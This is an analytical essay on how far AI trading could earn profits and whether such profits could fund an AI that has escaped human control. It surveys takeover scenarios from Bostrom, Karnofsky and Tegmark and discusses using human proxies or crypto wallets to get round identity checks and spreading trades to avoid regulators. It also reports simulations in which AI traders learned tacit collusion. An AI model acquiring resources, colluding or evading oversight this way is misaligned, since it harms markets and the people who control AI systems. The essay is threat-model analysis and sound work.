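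Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AI traders end up with the same strategy, however differently they started. Each buys or sells

(E[v | p] − p) / γ

where E[v | p] is the best estimate of the value from the price alone, and γ measures the cost of holding a larger position. A rational person with no private information would do the same, much like the uninformed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

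As the number of AI traders grows, their orders push the price towards that best estimate, so each trader's profit falls towards zero. Once there are many traders, doubling their number roughly halves each trader's position and the remaining gap between the price and the estimate. Each trader then makes about a quarter as much, and the whole group makes about half as much.

The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI in this model. They combine their private information with what they learn from the price, and they trade more cautiously because they know that others are learning from it too. Even naive humans, who ignore the information in prices, earn more than the AI when there is a lot of noise trading. The AI earns more than naive humans only when noise trading is low and human information is neither very good nor very poor. Very good private information is worth more than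 anything the AI can learn from the price, and the AI can learn little from the price when human information is very poor.

The result that humans always win depends on the assumption that the AI has no private information. Private information here means any estimate of the value that the price doesn't already reveal, so someone who understands a company's public accounts better than everyone else has it too. If an AI system reads those accounts better than any analyst, it takes the sophisticated human's place in the model and, by the same theorem, wins. The theorem compares informed traders with uninformed ones, so it doesn't show that people are better at trading than machines.

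The assumption fits the first Alpha Arena contest, where the AI models were given only market data, but not a language model that reads thousands of filings, or the AI analyst in the mutual-fund study, which found a large advantage in public data. Nor does it cover Medallion, which looks for patterns in past prices. In this model, the asset's value in each period is unrelated to its value in any other, so there are no such patterns to find.

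More generally, if a thousand funds use the same AI system to read the same filings, they all learn the same thing, crowd into the same trades, and compete with one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that systems with similar training data may also make the same mistakes, which then wouldn't cancel out in the price.

### AI traders that learn to hold back

AI traders profited more in an earlier study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulated traders that do have private information. When several informed traders compete in Kyle's model, they trade more than would maximize their combined profit. The simulated traders learned to trade less and kept their profits above the competitive level, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

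This happened in two ways. The first occurred when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored information. An unusual price move was then a sign that someone had traded too aggressively. The other traders responded by trading aggressively too, which reduced everyone's profits, so holding back became the better strategy.

In other conditions, the cause was a flaw in how the systems learned. An aggressive strategy can lose money through bad luck even if it is better on average. After such a loss, a system may permanently drop the strategy before it has enough results to show that the strategy is better. When every system does this, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

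The two studies make opposite assumptions about traders' size as well as their information. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, each AI trader is too small to affect the price, so holding back would achieve nothing. In the earlier study, a few large traders each move the price. The earlier study may be a better guide to a market with a few powerful AI systems, and the later one to a market with thousands of small accounts running the same model. So far, the evidence that AI traders cooperate by holding back comes from simulations. Such cooperation seems fragile, since a newcomer that doesn't hold back could take much of the profit.

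In Kyle's one-round model, even informed traders who cooperate perfectly to limit their trading earn no more in total than one of them would earn alone.

### Who else has the system?

A system's owner can therefore profit most while nobody else has one as good. In the same model, one equally well-informed rival cuts the owner's profit by 53%. Rivals whose systems make different mistakes from the owner's reduce that profit less.

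When a developer releases a better model to the public, every fund can use it the same day, so any remaining advantage must come from a fund's own data, cheaper trading or skill in using the model. A developer that kept the model to itself, or a fund that bought exclusive access, could have the advantage alone until someone else built an equally good model.

There is no reliable estimate of how long an AI system's trading advantage would last. The profit from trading on headlines shrank over about two years while language models were spreading, and the returns on published predictors fell within a few years. The Medallion fund has kept its advantage for more than three decades, but by hiring people who kept improving its methods and rarely left. A secret AI system would also need to keep improving, because rivals' models get better even if the rivals never learn how it works.

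The advantage can also shrink before rivals catch up, because market makers charge more once they notice that a trader's forecasts have improved. To keep the advantage, the trader has to trade less than the forecasts justify, or spread the orders across many markets so they are harder to recognise.

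## Could trading profits give an AI system great economic power?

An AI system that predicted prices better than anyone else would make money for its owner, at least until rivals caught up. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI describe scenarios in which an AI system that has escaped human control earns its own money, often partly by trading, and spends it on computers, property and people.

These scenarios involve two claims. The first is that trading could fund an AI's early needs, such as renting servers and paying people to help it. The second, which would require far more money, is that trading could give an AI, or whoever controls it, a large share of the world economy.

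### The argument and the reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes as "making money to spend on taking over the world". Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Medallion earns perhaps 3% of what all skilled traders make, which is far below that threshold.

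On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting people to rent servers and buy property where nobody could shut the AIs down. A huge population of AIs could then run there, making money "via e.g. quantitative finance" while they developed weapons and recruited more people. He assumes that there are a great many AIs, but not that they are much smarter than humans.

Others expect AI to predict far better than people can. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues that prediction has limits but that humans are probably not close to them. In a large forecasting contest, the best amateurs were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other contestants were 100 days ahead. An AI could follow many more lines of inquiry at once than those amateurs did. The paper also points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had better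 theories. Unlike the weather, though, prices move as soon as traders act on a good forecast.

The argument from market efficiency is that an AI's trading profits would be limited, because there are only so many wrong prices, the AI's own orders correct them, and rivals are looking for the same ones. Even so, the sums are large. Non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion in 2025, and Hudson River alone took in $11.4 billion in one quarter of 2026. Not all of that is high-frequency trading, but even races to trade first, its narrowest form, are worth about $5 billion a year. One AI forum commenter's estimate that an AI with the whole market for high-frequency trading "would still only be making a billion or two a year" is therefore far too low today.

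The commenter's main point, that such sums are tiny compared with the world economy, is better supported. All $114 billion is about 0.1% of world output. The commenter suggested that "taking over the world" should mean capturing about a quarter of world output. A quarter is now roughly $29 trillion a year.

### From $1 million to $10 billion

An AI that started with $1 million and reinvested all its profits would reach $10 billion in about 18 years at 66% a year, Medallion's average return before fees. At 1% per trading day, it would take 926 trading days, or under four years. Starting with $100,000 would add four and a half years at the slower rate and 11 months at the faster one.

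The faster rate is very optimistic. By the time the AI had $10 billion, it would be making $100 million a day, or $25 billion a year, more than three times what Medallion made in its best year.

Whatever the rate, it can last only until the AI reaches the capacity of its strategies. If *r* is its yearly return on a small sum and *P* is the most that it can earn from trading in a year, then

yearly profit = the smaller of *r* × capital and *P*

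Once the AI's trading profits reach the ceiling, they add the same sum to its wealth each year instead of multiplying it. With a ceiling of $6.6 billion a year, which is a 66% return on $10 billion, the AI would need 150 years to get from $10 billion to $1 trillion, compared with nine years without a ceiling. If it put its spare profits into an index fund returning 5% a year, it would reach $1 trillion in about 44 years, but most of that growth would come from owning shares, which takes no skill at prediction.

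Nobody knows how high the ceiling would be, so the table uses several possible values. The lowest is a little less than Medallion makes, and $40 billion is about what Jane Street took in during 2025. A ceiling of $100 billion is more than 40% of the middle estimate of what all the world's skilled traders make.

| Most that trading can earn in a year | Time to reach it at 66% a year | Time to reach it at 1% a day | As a share of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget | As a share of world output |
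|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 17.6 years | 3.0 years | 10% | 0.004% |
| $10 billion | 19.0 years | 3.3 years | 20% | 0.009% |
| $40 billion | 21.7 years | 3.9 years | 80% | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 23.5 years | 4.2 years | 200% | 0.09% |

Making the ceiling 20 times as high adds only about six years to the time the AI takes to reach it at the slower rate, and just over one year at the faster rate. An AI's percentage return therefore mainly determines how soon it gets rich, though its eventual wealth depends mainly on the ceiling.

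At the highest ceiling, an AI that saved all its trading profits and earned 5% a year on its savings would have about $3.3 trillion after 20 years. That would buy 5–6% of a US stock market worth $60 trillion, or control of quite a few large companies, but it would be far less than a quarter of the world economy.

### What the money would buy

An AI system's computing costs would depend on its goals. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. If each run cost $500 million, even the lowest ceiling in the table would pay for ten a year.

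But developing a leading model costs much more than its final training run, because researchers also use a lot of computing on experiments and unreleased models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final runs for its released models.

Budgets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). The company also has $441 billion of commitments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), which a trader making $10 billion a year would need 44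 years to pay.

A fixed trading income would also cover less of a leading AI company's computing budget each year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. An income that covered the full budget this year would cover a quarter of it next year and a sixteenth the year after. Budgets can't grow that fast for long, but while they do, a trader that can't increase its profits would fall further behind.

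An AI could need much less money at first, because once it exists it only has to pay for the computing it runs on. If renting one AI chip costs $3 an hour, $10 million a year would keep about 380 chips running continuously. To earn that much at a return of 66% a year, our AI would need about $15 million of capital, which it would have after five and a half years. At 1% a day, it would need about $4 million, which it could have in seven months. Both would take longer if the AI had to pay for its computing out of its profits along the way.

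Trading profits could pay for an AI system's early needs without extraordinary forecasting skill. The daily trader in the section on market impact, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 with the next day's returns, made about $0.7 million a year from one heavily traded share. Trading fourteen such shares with unrelated price moves would make about $10 million a year. But a correlation of 0.1 is far better than anything the public tests of language models have reliably shown, so today's models may not be able to do this. The main uncertainty is whether the AI can predict returns well enough to profit at all, because the sums are too small for its own effect on prices to matter much.

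### Searching thousands of small markets

An AI that can copy itself could study many markets that are too small to interest human analysts. Under the square-root law, an edge of 0.49% on a small company's share earned $54 per trade. That is too little for a person to live on, but it might easily cover the cost of running an AI for a few minutes each day to study the company.

If such opportunities had nothing to do with each other, their profits would add up. The figures below use the example shares from earlier sections and assume a fresh forecast for each share on each of 252 trading days:

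- 50,000 small companies with an edge of 0.49% each would earn about $690 million a year.
- 1,000 large companies with an edge of 0.2% each would earn about $750 million.
- The same large companies with an edge of 0.5% each would earn about $12 billion.
- With an edge of 1% each, they would earn about $93 billion.

Searching small markets therefore helps less than it seems to. Because of the cube rule, predicting large markets better is worth far more than adding small ones. (There may not be 1,000 shares with $1 billion of daily trading, but currencies and government bonds trade in larger amounts.)

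The last figure shows that a very high ceiling is conceivable. Earning that much would require forecasts for 1,000 companies at once that have a correlation of about 0.5 with the next day's returns, which is more than 30 times Medallion's implied skill. Other people would also have to keep losing $93 billion a year to the AI. Market makers would notice and charge more, and some of the losers would stop trading. We can't use the square-root law to predict how quickly that would happen, because no trader has ever been that good in that many markets.

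### Trading on its own discoveries

An AI might make a discovery that moves prices when other people learn of it. It would then have private information, even if it were no better than others at forecasting prices from public data.

Something close to this happened to bitcoin in December 2026. On the evening of 2 December, the US National Security Agency and other parts of the government warned that AI's growing mathematical ability had implications for the systems that protect digital communications. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a faster move to newer encryption. Bitcoin relies on cryptography to protect its owners' coins, and its price fell from close to $60,000 to just below $51,000 (Roberts 2026, *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*), a two-year low according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. There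 was no evidence that anyone had broken bitcoin's encryption.

The price fell further, to about $41,400, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the price recovered to $44,600.

Suppose that $40 billion of bitcoin and bitcoin futures change hands on a normal day and the price moves by 3%. A trader who knew about the warning in advance and sold $4 billion would have pushed the price down by about 1%, and made roughly $560 million when it fell by 15%. A trader who made ten discoveries like that in a year would earn $5.6 billion, which is still less than Medallion makes. A much larger position would earn more if the trader could find enough buyers.

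The trader would still have needed to guess how the market would react. The statement confirming the discoveries sounds like bad news for bitcoin, but the price rose because traders had feared worse. A rumour was circulating that OpenAI could make ordinary computers solve the relevant problems as efficiently as quantum computers, and its researchers denied it. Someone who had seen only the text of the statement in advance might well have bet the wrong way, like the players with tomorrow's front page.

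An AI company may also know more than other people about AI itself. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors had expected AI to transform the economy soon, interest rates after inflation would have been higher, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. They estimated that if the market was wrong about AI, there was "easily $1 trillion" to be made in US government bonds alone.

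That is a rough estimate of the error across the whole bond market. One trader could profit from only part of it, since betting against the bonds would push their prices towards the right level. The trader would also have to wait until other investors changed their minds, which might take years. Situational Awareness had a similar view of AI's future and still lost two thirds of its capital in a month.

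Private discoveries probably raise the limit on an AI's trading profits, because each one creates a new opportunity that rivals can't find in public data. The increase depends on how often the AI makes discoveries that move large markets. If it makes many valuable discoveries, it may earn more by selling products based on them than by betting on how investors will react.

### Making things instead of trading

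*The Tale of the Omega Team*, the story that opens physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, is about this choice. A secret team inside a technology company builds an extremely capable AI and first has it do small online jobs that usually go to people. The team doubles its money every eight hours, but soon can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention, because there are only so many jobs.

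The team then considers the stock market. New rules on derivatives limit what it can do there, and although the AI would beat other investors, the team expects to make far more by selling its own products. The team could also hack into companies for inside information, but decides that this isn't worth the attention it might attract. It starts a film company instead, which takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

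The story is fiction, but real AI companies have since added revenue even faster. The film company's $100 million a day is about $37 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. That $75 billion increase is nearly twice what Jane Street took in during 2025.

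Revenue is not the same as wealth. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The loss is so much larger than the company's computing bill that most of it probably reflects changes in the paper value of its financial obligations. Even so, Anthropic has to spend a large part of its revenue on computing, while Jane Street keeps most of its revenue as profit.

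A trader earns alpha only if somebody else does worse than the market. A company's customers, by contrast, pay because they expect to gain too, so its sales can keep growing as long as it makes things people want. Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AIs could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. His argument works better if the AIs earn their money by doing useful work, since they might build such an economy that way without trading any shares.

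Trading profits could give an AI the money to start buying companies and running them better. Suppose it spends $10 billion on a company that earns $500 million a year, and then runs the company so well that it earns $1.5 billion a year. If investors still value the company at 20 times its earnings, it is now worth $30 billion. The $20 billion gain is three times what Medallion makes in a year, and it doesn't have to come from other traders' losses. The AI can then borrow against the company, or sell it and buy another.

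Growth from buying and improving companies could continue well after trading profits stop growing, but it also has limits. Rivals with similar AI systems would improve their companies too, which would push down prices and profits. Sellers would ask for higher prices once they knew who was buying. Competition authorities can block large takeovers, and factories take time to build. So if an AI did gain control of a large part of the economy, trading would probably have supplied only its first few billion dollars.

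### Accounts, lenders and regulators

An AI trading for itself can't legally own a brokerage account, and brokers have to check who their customers are. It would need a person or a company to act for it, as in Karnofsky's scenario, and they could take the money or go to the police. An AI could trade cryptocurrencies more easily, because anyone with the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. Cryptocurrency markets might be enough for an AI's early needs, but they are much smaller than the markets for shares and bonds.

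To borrow, a fund also has to satisfy a bank about who owns it and how it makes money. The bank can later demand more cash when the fund is least able to provide it. An AI that traded only with its own capital would avoid these demands, but it would probably grow much more slowly than 66% a year, since Medallion needed heavy borrowing to reach that rate.

Large profits are also hard to hide. Exchanges and regulators can see which accounts placed which orders, and big investment managers in the US have to publish many of their share holdings every quarter. An AI could spread its trades over many accounts, but it would need more helpers, any of whom might expose it. Its combined orders would also still move prices.

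In the US, people may generally trade on their own research, even if it is much better than everyone else's, but not on information they have stolen or have a duty to keep confidential. An employee of an AI company who bet against bitcoin before the warning would probably have broken this rule. An AI that traded secretly on its developer's discoveries would expose whoever held the account to the same charge.

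In a comment on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI that could only trade might still make trillions of dollars for whoever controlled it. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let one trader become that dominant. That claim is untested, and stock markets stayed open when Jane Street took in $39.6 billion in 2025. But India temporarily barred the firm from its markets over alleged gains of 48.4 billion rupees (well under $1 billion), so a regulator can act long before a trader has trillions.

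Most of these barriers hardly matter to an AI that works openly for a licensed trading firm, which already has accounts, lenders and lawyers. The profits belong to the firm's owners, and the AI gains economic power only if they let it decide how to spend the money or if it finds a way to take the money. Hedge funds and trading firms that use AI could become much richer even if no AI system escapes human control.
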